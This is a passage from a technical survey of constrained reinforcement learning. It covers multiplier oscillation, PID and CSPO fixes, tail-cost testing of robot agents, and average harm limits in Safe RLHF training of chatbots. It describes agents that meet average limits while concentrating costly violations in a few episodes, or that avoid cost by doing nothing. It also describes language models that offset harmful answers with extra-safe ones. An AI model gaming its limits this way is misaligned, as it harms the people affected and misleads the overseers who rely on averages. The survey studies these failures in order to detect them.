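In the table, λ stays near 0.3, so the average excess is at most about 7.5 after 100 rounds and about 0.075 after 10,000. Shmueli and Shperberg prove this bound for their method. If λ grows more slowly than in proportion to the number of rounds, the bound shrinks to zero, and the long-run average cost meets the limit.

They acknowledge that the bound doesn't limit the number of episodes that exceed the budget or guarantee that the policy ever settles. λ may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If no change that the program tries can bring the average cost below 50, λ rises by 0.01 every round in the example, and the average excess stays at 25. Shmueli and Shperberg give a one-step case where this happens even though a safe action exists. The learned cost model doesn't capture the cost of an unsafe action, so training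 never moves away from that action, however large λ becomes.

If a developer stops training at a random late round in the table and releases the final policy, one time in four the agent is always reckless, with a cost of 100, and otherwise it is always careful, with a reward of 10. The guarantee applies to a mixture policy, in which the developer saves the policy from every round and picks one at random for each episode, and not to either of these agents alone.

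Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that storing the mixture takes a lot of memory and that any single policy in it may violate the limit badly. Averaging the weights of the saved neural networks can't replace the mixture, because the averaged network generally doesn't behave like a random choice among the originals.

### Guarantees that don't let errors cancel

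Researchers measure learning by regret, the total shortfall over all rounds. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, a 2020 paper, drew attention to two ways of adding up violations. One counts unused budget as a negative violation, so a round under the limit can cancel one over it, while the other counts only the excess. Over 1,000 late rounds in the example, the first total is zero, and the second is 18,750 because 250 rounds each exceed the limit by 75. The paper could bound only the first total for multiplier methods and left the second as an open question.

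Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a partial answer. Their method adds a penalty on the square of the excess, which discourages the large swings. Over K episodes, the total excess grows roughly as the square root of K, so the share of episodes in which the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit by more than a given amount shrinks towards zero. The method starts by running a policy that the designer already knows to be safe, and it solves a harder problem in each round than the ordinary loop does.

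Müller and colleagues (2024) achieved a shrinking average excess with the ordinary loop by adding a small bonus for randomness in the policy, called an entropy bonus, and shrinking λ slightly in every round. In simulations on small problems, methods without these additions kept accumulating violations, so the cancellation happens in practice too.

With a bonus of 1 times the entropy, the best policy for a given λ gives each option a probability proportional to e^score, so it changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping. Starting from λ = 0.30 with the same step size of 0.0004, the average cost is 48 in the first round, 28 in the second and 26 in the third, before settling at 25. The final policy is careful in 69% of episodes, brisk in 7.5% and reckless in 23.5%, and λ ends at about 0.311. The expected reward is 17.35, which is 0.15 lower than without the bonus. A bonus ten times smaller would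 barely reduce the reward, but the policy would again change so sharply with λ that the step size would have to be several times smaller.

Lu and colleagues extend this approach with proofs about the final policy alone. Their proofs don't assume, as earlier ones often did, that every episode could begin in any state, which real tasks rarely allow. In their test, an agent chose between two options under one limit. An older method's policies kept oscillating, while their final policy approached the best reward without violating the limit.

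Their most practical method makes a single policy improvement between updates of λ, and halving the final error takes about 11 times as many improvements. An earlier guarantee by Müller and colleagues, for episodes of fixed length, would require about 1,000 times as many. If the program solves each round almost exactly, the factor is 4, but each round takes more computation. These proofs cover problems with a finite number of states and actions, or policies of a simple mathematical form, but not the large neural networks that most agents use.

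The proofs remove the swings between one round and the next, but the final policy can still concentrate its cost in a few episodes.

### Controlling the price

A practical remedy from 2020 treats λ as a control knob. The ordinary update adds up past excesses, which engineers call integral control. A heating system that worked this way would keep turning up the boiler for as long as the room was too cold. The boiler would be at its hottest just as the room reached the right temperature, and the room would then overheat. Stooke and colleagues borrow the standard cure, PID control, and set

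λ = K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost,

or zero if the sum is negative. The proportional term, K_P, raises the price as soon as cost goes over the limit. The derivative term, K_D, raises it while cost is still climbing, even below the limit. The accumulated term has to stay, because it is the only one that can hold a positive price once the excess is zero.

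In the example, an agent that gradually adjusts its probabilities settles at 25% reckless episodes once the program adds a proportional term to the multiplier. The term makes the multiplier high when cost peaks, which damps the swing. For an agent that finds the best policy at each multiplier value, PID control can't remove the problem, because no value makes the mixture better than both careful and reckless work.

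Stooke and colleagues tested the idea on PPO with simulated robots that earn reward for reaching goals and incur cost when they touch hazards. Without the proportional and derivative terms, a faster integral update reduced the swings in cost, but the fastest updates also reduced the reward, as the multiplier jumped between extremes and the agent spent much of its training reacting to it. Adding the proportional term removed most of the swings across a wide range of settings and kept the reward high. On one task, adding the derivative term also removed an initial overshoot that remained with the integral and proportional terms alone.

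Later comparisons are less favorable to PID control. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran the PID version on nine simulated tasks. On the navigation task PointGoal, it earned a reward of 6.4 at an average cost of 25.1, while ordinary PPO-Lagrangian earned 21.8 at 22.0. Shmueli and Shperberg tried a PID-controlled multiplier in a battle from the video game StarCraft, with a limit of zero lost units. The multiplier rose to 8.3 and the team won no battles, whereas with a multiplier fixed at 1 it won 97% of battles and lost an average of 1.75 units. Both results may partly reflect the settings, since PID control adds two parameters to tune.

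The controller's settings are awkward to choose because λ depends on the units of reward, so they have to change whenever the scale of the rewards does. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost part of each update so that, at λ = 1, it has the same strength as the reward part. With this change, training on one task went almost identically when they multiplied or divided the rewards by 10.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, a 2026 paper, uses a controller that estimates the overall disturbance to the cost, including the upward pressure from reward learning, and compensates for it. The ordinary update and PID control are special cases of this method. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2026, replaces the single λ with a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier. This makes the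 swings worse at first, partly because the network tends to set the multiplier too high for safe states near dangerous ones. The paper adds a quadratic penalty to reduce the swings.

### Correcting the policy directly

Other methods keep the slow multiplier and change the policy update instead. CSPO, by Belouadah and colleagues, adds a correction whenever the agent is over its limit. The correction depends on the excess and on how steeply cost changes with the policy. If cost is 10 over the limit and falls by 5 for each unit of policy change, the boundary is about 2 units away. If it falls by 50, the boundary is 0.2 units away, and a correction that suits the first case would overshoot. The correction is meant to cover a fixed fraction of the distance, 0.85 on walking and swimming tasks and 0.3 on navigation tasks. Because it is zero within the limit, it doesn't change which policies solve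 the original problem.

With a cost limit of 25, CSPO's average cost ended below the limit on all nine tasks. On the four navigation tasks, it also earned the highest reward of any method within the limit. It did worse on HalfCheetah, a running robot, earning 2,008 at a cost of 15.5 while another method, FOCOPS, earned 2,871 at 20.3. By design, CSPO took longer to recover from a violation where the cost function was steep. For a simulated humanoid, recovery took about 6 rounds of training in steep regions and 2 in flat ones.

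CSPO acts only above the limit. The boundary-seeking method of Fan and colleagues acts on both sides. It starts from the directions in which small changes to the policy raise reward and cost fastest, and combines two moves:

- It removes from the reward direction the part that changes cost, so the agent gains reward while its cost stays roughly the same.
- It adds a push along the cost direction, proportional to the distance from the limit. The push lowers cost when the agent is over the limit and raises it when the agent is under.

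Suppose the policy has two adjustable numbers, the reward direction is (3, 4) and the cost direction is (5, 0). Removing the part of the reward direction that lies along the cost direction leaves (0, 4). If the update also pushes the agent toward its limit by 0.1 per unit of distance, an agent that is 5 under the limit moves by (0.5, 4) and one that is 5 over moves by (−0.5, 4). An ordinary penalty would give the same updates with λ = 0.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, but the program calculates λ afresh for each update instead of accumulating it, so λ doesn't lag behind.

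Fan and colleagues prove that the average cost approaches the limit from either side when the program knows both directions and the cost exactly. If training ends at a single policy, no small change that keeps the cost the same can improve its reward to first order. The proof doesn't cover the version they ran, which estimates everything from samples.

On PointGoal, the new method earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO, neither of which uses a learned multiplier. Its cost stayed near the limit, while theirs stayed well below it. The experiment covers only one task and doesn't include PPO-Lagrangian or CSPO, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for a ranking of the methods.

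Pushing the agent to the boundary is right only when the best policy lies there. If the agent in the example could earn 60 at a cost of 10, the push would still raise its cost towards 25. In effect, λ becomes negative and training rewards the agent for causing complaints.

### Carrying the multiplier into deployment

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the swings and use them. During training, the agent observes λ and learns what to do for every value of it. After training, the policy is fixed, but the software keeps updating λ from the costs the agent incurs, and the agent switches behaviour as λ changes.

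In the example, the deployed agent would follow the table and end up working recklessly in every fourth episode and carefully in the others, without choosing at random. λ reflects how much past costs exceeded the limit. The researchers prove that, if this continues indefinitely, the average cost meets the limit with probability one and the reward comes close to the best possible. In a larger patrol task with four regions, all 100 test runs met the minimum share of time for every region.

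The guarantee holds only if λ keeps updating without interruption. The procedure starts λ at zero, so the agent ignores cost at first. With the step size in the table, its first six episodes are one extreme and five reckless ones, with an average cost of 150. If an operator restarted the software every six episodes, resetting λ to zero, the agent would keep repeating those six episodes. Starting λ at 0.3 fixes this in the example, but the right value is seldom known in advance. A smaller step size brings the long-run reward closer to the best possible, but the agent exceeds the cost limit by more in total before λ first reaches 0.3.

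Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, found a similar problem in simulated mobile phone networks, where base stations have energy budgets and users have limits on how often they change station. They compared multipliers that change once per episode with multipliers that build up at every step. The second kind needed far less training, and one policy was close to its final performance after a single episode. But under tight budgets, these multipliers rose too late to spread use of the budget over the episode, until the researchers rescaled them. Neither kind can guarantee that every run stays within its budget, so a separate rule blocks any action that would exceed it.

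### Below, on or above the limit

The final costs of trained agents varied widely in the experiments by Belouadah and colleagues, where every task had a cost limit of 25. Each final cost is an average over the last 100 rounds of training, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the data.

| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID control | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 25.5 | 26.4 | 18.0 |
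| HalfCheetah | 24.6 | 24.2 | 15.5 |
| Hopper | 22.6 | 21.4 | 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 30.5 | 24.7 | 4.8 |
| CarButton | 25.8 | 32.7 | 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.8 | 24.6 | 24.0 |
| PointButton | 24.1 | 24.0 | 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 22.0 | 25.1 | 23.7 |

The ordinary multiplier and PID control each ended above the limit on four tasks and below it on five. Six of these eight violations were by less than 2, so a slightly lower limit during training would probably have prevented them.

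Using more of the budget didn't always bring more reward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, CSPO used 7.1 of its cost budget of 25 and earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and PID control, which both used over 20. The best policy would probably use the whole budget, but these agents are some way from that policy, and part of their cost comes from clumsiness.

An agent can also stay below the limit because it has learned very little. Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams that jointly control a simulated robot, with a cost for exceeding a speed limit. After a million steps, two older methods had an average cost of at most 0.3 against a limit of 25, because their robots had hardly learned to move. The new method earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward, at costs of 17.4, 0.5 and 16.6 on the three robots. On the first robot, the cost had been 83 after 800,000 steps, more than three times the limit.

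The ordinary update can also raise λ much faster than it lowers it. A round without cost lowers λ by the step size times the budget d, while a bad round can raise it by much more. In the table, one extreme round adds 0.15, which takes 15 zero-cost rounds to undo. With a budget of 2.5, undoing the same round would take 159. With a budget of zero, λ can never fall, so its final value depends on the length of training and the step size. A tight limit can therefore leave an agent far too cautious after one bad stretch early in training.

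If the step size for λ is too small, the agent can finish training with its cost still above the limit. This happened in some of Shmueli and Shperberg's tests with tight limits, where λ rose too slowly. With a step size ten times larger, the agent met the limit but earned a lower reward.

The record of λ during training helps distinguish these cases. If λ is still rising at the end, the agent hasn't yet responded to the penalty, or can't. If λ swings, the final policy depends on when training stopped. A developer could search the saved policies for one that meets the limit, but in the swinging example only the always-careful policies do. They leave all 25 units unused and earn 10, although training passed hundreds of times over a policy that earns 17.5.

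## Testing a trained agent on its worst episodes

Researchers usually report a trained agent's average cost, which doesn't show how much the cost varies between episodes. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve trained agents for 10,000 episodes each. Two of them were trained with the same algorithm, TRPO-Lagrangian, and the same average cost limit of 25. One controls a four-legged robot with a speed limit, and the other steers a small robot to goals past hazards. Their average costs were almost identical, at 29.8 and 29.3. The four-legged robot's cost never went above 100 in an episode, but the other robot's did in 209 of its 10,000 episodes.

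The average limit did make very costly episodes rarer. On the task with hazards, TRPO without a limit exceeded a cost of 100 in 12.3% of episodes, about six times as often as with the limit. But on the walking task, a PPO-Lagrangian agent trained with the same limit of 25 exceeded 100 in 80% of episodes. GS and colleagues trained only one agent per method and task, so another training run might give quite different figures.

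### Worst-tenth costs on standard tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst tenth of episodes directly, using Safety-Gymnasium, a public set of simulated robot tasks that many researchers in this field use. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, each violation adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is 25. They trained agents for a million steps, then ran each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout.

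The tests covered five standard algorithms. Three combine a general-purpose learning algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, while CPO and FOCOPS build the limit into each policy update. The tasks were PointGoal navigation, where PointGoal2 has more hazards than PointGoal1, and PointButton, in which a robot has to press the right buttons. Each row averages one to four training runs.

| Algorithm | Task | Reward | Average cost | Average of worst tenth |
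|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

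The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The title *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* fits only the CPO row. The other eight rows also exceed the average limit, most by a factor of two or more, so an ordinary report of average cost would have shown that they were unsafe.

A second experiment covered four navigation tasks and produced two more cases that fit the title, both on PointPush1, where the robot pushes an object to a goal. SAC-Lagrangian averaged a cost of 8 over all episodes and 76 over the worst tenth. A method of Tetteh and Fleming's own averaged 20 over all episodes and 204 over the worst tenth. The worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall mean, and both agents came close to that maximum. About 95% of SAC-Lagrangian's total cost came from a tenth of its episodes.

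All three of these agents had hardly learned their tasks. CPO earned 2.9 on a task where others earned 25, and both agents on PointPush1 earned about zero. An agent that was optimal under a limit on average cost would earn a high reward from its costly episodes, so these look more like accidents. Two details of the experiment fit that reading. Every agent took its average action at each step instead of choosing at random, so the differences between episodes came from the layouts. In a separate run of 40 episodes per task, the costliest navigation episodes built up their cost over long stretches, as a robot stuck among hazards would.

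### Agents that do the task well

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner example, a small maze with a short path and a long path to the goal. The long path always costs 4. The short path earns more reward and usually costs 2, but it costs 20 in the 15% of episodes when a guard is there, and the agent can't see the guard in advance. The average cost of the short path is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, just inside the limit of 5. All ten agents trained under an average limit took the short path, which met the limit even though 15% of their episodes cost four times that much.

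A limit of 5 on the worst 5% of episodes rules out the short path. Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) found the long path in six of ten training runs, and McCarthy and colleagues' ORAC found it in all ten. When the guard was present in only 10% of episodes, WCSAC found it in three runs and ORAC in eight. In the failed runs, WCSAC agents could get stuck and take neither path.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) includes a similar case among the robot tasks. The paper compares eleven methods trained under a cost limit of zero and reports the share of episodes with no violations. On a task where a car drives in circles, a method called RCPO had one of the highest rewards, an average cost of 13 and no violations in 90% of episodes, so the other 10% had an average cost of about 130. This agent would have easily met an average limit of 25. Its cost varied a lot between the five training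 runs, so one or two bad runs may account for much of the total.

On the four hardest navigation tasks, the safest agents avoided violations in 84% to 93% of episodes, but all of them earned negative rewards. Wagner and colleagues' method kept its reward positive but avoided violations in only 66% to 79% of episodes. The researchers also raised the limit to 15 for the other methods. On the easier tasks, agents trained with those methods used the extra allowance and violated the rules more often, without earning much more reward.

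In some tasks, the worst episodes are not much worse than the average. McCarthy and colleagues also tested agents that heat a building through random power cuts, with a cost for every hour in which the temperature is wrong. For an agent under an average limit, the cost was 861 in the worst 5% of months, against an average of 773. Nearly every month contains many small deviations, so the months have similar costs and the average is a fair summary.

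### Stricter limits on the navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming tried to bring the worst tenth within budget on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, using four families of stricter limits in 38 training runs:

- In 13 runs, a network predicted which states lead to violations, and the predictions decided where the agent could pursue reward and where it had to focus on safety.
- In 4 runs, the agent observed its remaining budget, as in *Sauté RL*.
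- In 12 runs, λ followed the costs of the ten most recent episodes, through either their worst tenth or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- In 9 runs, a network estimated the distribution of future cost for each action, and the agent paid for the predicted worst outcomes.

All four methods failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the reward fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. Among the methods with a multiplier, only agents with λ close to zero kept a high reward, and their average costs were far over budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task, so a penalty strong enough to keep it away from the hazards also keeps it from the goals.

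These results are weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of runs. Each configuration ran once, and the standard 100-episode test covers only 17 agents, one of which had no limit. The signals were also noisy. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so in some runs λ jumped around depending on which recent episode was worst.

McCarthy and colleagues got a much better result on modified versions of the same two tasks. Their episodes had 400 steps and a cost budget of 10, the same per step as 25 in 1,000. On PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian earned a reward of 35.1, with an average cost of 15.5 overall and 31.0 in the worst quarter of episodes. ORAC, which limits the average cost of the worst quarter, cut that average by two thirds, to 10.0, and earned 32.8, or 93% of SAC-Lagrangian's reward. On PointButton1, ORAC ended slightly over the limit, at 12.7, and earned 11.2 against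 SAC-Lagrangian's 14.6.

So the collapse that Tetteh and Fleming saw is probably not a fixed property of these tasks. McCarthy and colleagues trained for five million steps instead of one million, used ten training runs per method, and simulated longer time steps, and any of these could explain the difference. Their criterion was also milder. If the worst quarter of episodes averages 10, the worst tenth can average up to 25, which is two and a half times their budget.

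### Where the worst tenth stayed within budget

Tetteh and Fleming had more success with robots that run or walk under a speed limit. Their method, OQ-SAC, is a variant of ORAC with a fixed λ that they chose by hand for each task. They counted a method as safe on a task only if the worst tenth of episodes had a cost of at most 25 in every training run. OQ-SAC met this criterion on three of four speed-limit tasks. On the fourth, four of five runs passed and the other reached 28.3. Neither OQ-SAC nor the two standard methods tested with it met the criterion on any of four navigation tasks.

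The successful agents left almost all of their budget unused. OQ-SAC's average costs on the four running and walking tasks were 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.4. This caution reduced reward only slightly on at least one task, HalfCheetah, where OQ-SAC earned 2,868, 9% less than a PPO-Lagrangian agent with an average cost of 548.

The tail penalty was not necessary on HalfCheetah or Hopper. A version that penalized the average cost instead of the worst outcomes was also safe in every run, and on Hopper it earned more reward than the full method (1,246 against 877). Ordinary multiplier methods could also pass when trained with a budget below the real one. SAC-Lagrangian with a training budget of 10 earned 1,693 on HalfCheetah, and PPO-Lagrangian with a training budget of 5 earned 1,319 on Hopper, both with no cost in their worst tenth of episodes. No training budget tested made PPO-Lagrangian safe on HalfCheetah.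 Each of these results comes from a single training run.

Their explanation is that the tail is controllable when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in reward. In 200 test episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within budget every time on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of the time on Walker2d, with high rewards on both. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in reward.

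This partly restates the result, because an agent whose episodes are nearly all safe will usually have a safe tail. It also describes agents after training, so a designer can't use it to predict which tasks will be difficult. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that every task on which some method succeeded involved running or walking, and every task on which all methods failed involved navigation, so any other difference between the two groups could be the real cause. For instance, a running robot controls its speed directly, whereas the hazards in a navigation task move with every new layout.

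To study this within one kind of task, they varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1 and kept everything else the same, including λ.

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within budget | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

More hazards generally meant a worse tail, but the agent with two hazards was an exception, and none of the five agents was safe. With one training run per row, the exception may just be an unlucky run. It still shows that counting safe episodes can hide how bad the unsafe ones are. The agent stayed within budget in 94% of episodes, but the other six must have averaged between 177 and 194 to produce an average of 116 over the worst tenth.

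### What to run and what to record

GS and colleagues point out that an inspector can do most of this testing without access to the agent's internals. This matters because a vendor may supply only a program that receives observations and returns actions. A reasonable procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the budget, the share of violations that is acceptable and the number of episodes before seeing any results.
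2. Run the agent exactly as it will run in use, including its randomness and any software that can block its actions.
3. For each episode, record the total cost without discounting, the reward, whether the agent completed the task, and the conditions it faced.
4. Report the average cost, the share of episodes above d, the average of the worst tenth, and the single highest cost.
5. Repeat the calculations for each kind of situation, and look closely at the worst episodes for something they have in common.

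The second step matters because testers often switch off an agent's randomness to get cleaner results. In the example, the best policy under the average limit would then always take its most likely action, which is to work carefully, and its measured cost would be zero.

A test should record whether the agent completes its task, because an agent can keep its cost low by doing nothing or by ending the episode early. GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the agent goes over budget or doesn't complete the task. A PPO-Lagrangian agent that drove a car to goals exceeded a budget of 100 in only 3.7% of episodes, but it didn't complete the task in 10.1%, and 13.7% of episodes counted as failures. Wagner and colleagues use a related measure, the average reward with every violating episode counted as zero. On the harder version of the goal task, a method called CUP had an ordinary average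 reward of 7.2 but scored 0.95 on this measure, because only 15% of its episodes had no violation.

A histogram of the costs is also useful. Tetteh and Fleming plotted 200 episodes of a SAC-Lagrangian agent on HalfCheetah and found two separate clusters, one with low costs and one with costs far over budget. In 85 of the 200 episodes, the cost was more than ten times the budget. The average cost of an agent like this describes almost none of its episodes, and the two clusters are a reason to check whether it behaves in two different ways.

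The budget in the test also needs to match the harm that matters. GS and colleagues used a budget of 100 for their main results, although the agents had trained with 25. At 100, the TRPO-Lagrangian agent on the goal task met their standard of at most 5% failures. Averaged over a range of small disturbances, the upper bound on its failure rate was about 3% with a budget of 100 and 48% with a budget of 25. For the walking robot, the bound was about 3% at 100 and 80% at 25.

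### How many episodes a test needs

In the example, the best policy under the CVaR limit is reckless in an average of one episode in 160, so 53% of 100-episode tests include no reckless episodes. A tester needs 478 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, because that is the smallest n for which (159/160)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| The violation happens in | Chance that 100 episodes miss it | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one |
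|---|---|---|
| 1 episode in 20 | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 160 | 53% | 478 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 29,956 |

The last column is roughly three times the number of episodes per violation. By the same rule, if n test episodes contain no violation, the tester can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/n.

A test of 100 episodes is therefore good at rejecting bad agents but poor at confirming that an agent is good. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation results, the worst episodes were so far over budget that ten of them were enough to reject the agents. Their positive results are less secure. Even if all 100 test episodes have zero cost, up to 3% of the agent's episodes could still contain violations. If each of those cost 1,000, the worst tenth of all episodes would average nearly 300.

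A single failure also shouldn't automatically disqualify an agent, since even a good agent will sometimes fail in a long enough test. GS and colleagues list how many episodes are needed to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5%. The test needs 45 episodes if the agent never fails, 77 if it fails once, 105 if it fails twice and 306 if it fails ten times. A good agent is more likely to pass a longer test. An agent with a true failure rate of 2.5% has a 32% chance of completing 45 episodes without a failure, but about an 85% chance of failing at most ten times in 306. The tester has to choose the length in advance, because running more episodes until the agent passes would invalidate the calculation.

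*ProbTest* (2025) applies similar reasoning to automatic tests of programs that behave randomly. The tester chooses the smallest violation probability worth catching. On small reinforcement learning tasks, the method found a violation in at least 99% of attempts when the true probability, estimated from 100,000 runs, was above the chosen minimum.

Averages need more data than yes/no counts when a single episode can be very costly. The general bound that GS and colleagues use for the average cost allows for any distribution between 0 and 1,000. Even with 10,000 episodes, it adds a margin of 15, so the measured average would have to be 10 or less to certify a limit of 25. (Part of this margin pays for testing nine conditions at once.)

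The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is even harder to bound. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes a bound that follows work by Thomas and Learned-Miller. With 95% confidence and α = 0.1, this bound is never below the highest possible cost when the test has fewer than 150 episodes, whatever happens in them. Suppose an agent always works briskly, at a cost of 20 per episode, and the tester knows only that no episode can cost more than 400. Using the bound to show that the worst tenth averages at most 25 would then take about 865,000 episodes.

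Counting the episodes that cost more than 20 works much better in this case. If a share p of episodes costs more than 20, and none can cost more than 400, the worst tenth averages at most 20 + 380 × p/0.1. This bound stays within 25 as long as p is at most about 0.13%. If 2,276 test episodes all cost 20 or less, that is enough to show p is this low with 95% confidence. A tester who knows the highest possible cost, or can cap it by stopping episodes, needs far fewer tests.

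### Testing each situation

An overall test can miss a problem that occurs only in some conditions. If crowded episodes make up 1% of all episodes, a test of 478 will contain about five of them. A better test gives each situation its own quota of episodes and weights the results by how often each situation occurs. The test for each situation then has to be stricter, as it does when a designer tests several policies. With nine situations and 95% confidence overall, catching a violation that occurs in 1 episode in 160 takes 829 episodes per situation, or about 7,500 in total.

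GS and colleagues tested their agents this way, adding random errors to the sensor readings and to the actions. Errors in the actions made almost no difference to the TRPO-Lagrangian agent on the goal task. Sensor errors scaled to 5% of each reading's range cut its reward from 21.7 to 3.6 and raised the share of episodes with a cost above 100 from 2.1% to 8.2%. Its average cost fell from 29.3 to 26.1, so anyone monitoring only the average would have concluded that the agent had become safer.

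This agent was trained to behave well under a limit that covered only perfect sensors. He and colleagues check for this weakness in each state the robot passed through in testing. Their software works out the range of actions the network could produce if every reading were slightly off, then simulates nine actions from that range to see whether any leads to a collision. The agent with the lowest average cost passed this check in 97.4% of states, compared with 99.1% for their own method.

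This check can't replace counting collisions. An agent trained without a limit passed it in 98.4% of states, the second-best result, but collided in 15% of its episodes. One bad state out of hundreds is enough for a crash, so a high share of safe states, like a low average cost, can hide a poor record over whole episodes.

Very rare failures call for a different approach because random testing takes too long to find them. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares search methods by how many tests and how much time they take to find a first failure. In 19 of the experiments, 100,000 tests found no failures. On one task, one method needed nearly six times as many tests as another but found a failure sooner, presumably because it spent less time choosing each test.

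This kind of search can find examples of failure, but it can't measure how often failures happen, because the software picks the cases most likely to go wrong. To check a limit on an average, a probability or the worst tenth of episodes, the tester still needs a test in which each kind of episode is as common as it will be in use. If the limit applies to every episode, a single failure shows that the agent violates it, so a search is the better use of the tester's time.

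## Language models trained under an average limit on harm

For a chatbot, an episode can be a single answer, and a limit on harmful answers can fail in the same way as a limit on collisions. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices and scores each answer. Training then raises the language model's average score while penalizing it for moving far from its starting point. The single score must cover both helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, the more complete answer is also the more harmful one.

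### Two scores and an average limit

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harm. Their annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to each question once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which is meant to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero.

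The researchers first required every answer to have a harm score of zero or below. Because that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limited the average score instead. A Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily harm is penalized and, much as in the usual training loop, rises when the average is over the limit. Here, though, each update multiplies λ by a factor that depends on λ itself, instead of adding to it, so λ recovers slowly once it has fallen. When the average is 5 over the limit, the settings from the first round of training raise λ from 1 to about 1.05, but from 0.1 to only 0.1005.

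Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find new prompts that drew out harmful answers, and they lowered the limit on the average harm score from 0 to −3. According to human raters, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53% to 2.45%, and helpfulness improved. In a separate comparison, none of seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable penalty. Because the prompts, the cost model and the limit all changed across the three rounds, the drop in harmful answers can't be attributed to the average limit alone.

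### Harmless answers as credit

Harm scores can be negative, so under a limit on the average score, a very harmless answer can offset a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives two answers that score −10 and +5, and the average of −2.5 is within a limit of zero although the second answer is unsafe. If scores couldn't be negative, a limit on the average would also limit how often high scores occur.

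If no answer can score below −10, a model can give harmful answers scoring +5 two thirds of the time and still average zero. If scores have no minimum, almost every answer can be harmful without raising the average above zero. The penalty also rewards the model for making safe answers safer. At λ = 1, moving an answer from −5 to −15 reduces the penalty as much as moving one from +5 to −5, although only the second change prevents any harm. Peng and colleagues warn that this can make a model too restrictive on some prompts and unsafe on others.

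Peng and colleagues tested this by choosing three sets of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average harm score was above, near or below zero. They then trained the model on each set five times, with different random seeds. On the third set, the average was already within the limit before training, although nearly half of the answers were unsafe. Training under the average limit therefore had little to correct, and they report that it brought no further improvement in safety. In the last steps of training, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe.

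The average limit did help when the model started out over it. On a standard set of test prompts, Alpaca-7B had an average harm score of 6.24, above the limit of 0, and gave safe answers 44% of the time. The version that Dai and colleagues released after their first round had an average of −12.5 and gave safe answers 91% of the time. However, much of that version's safety may come from being so far below the limit.

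*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) shows what can happen when a model does use up its allowed average harm. The researchers trained a model of similar size with a method that needs less computation because it learns from ranked pairs of answers without a reinforcement learning loop. They then scored five answers to each of 2,000 prompts.

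| Model | Reward | Average harm score | Spread of harm scores | Estimated share above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 | 13% |
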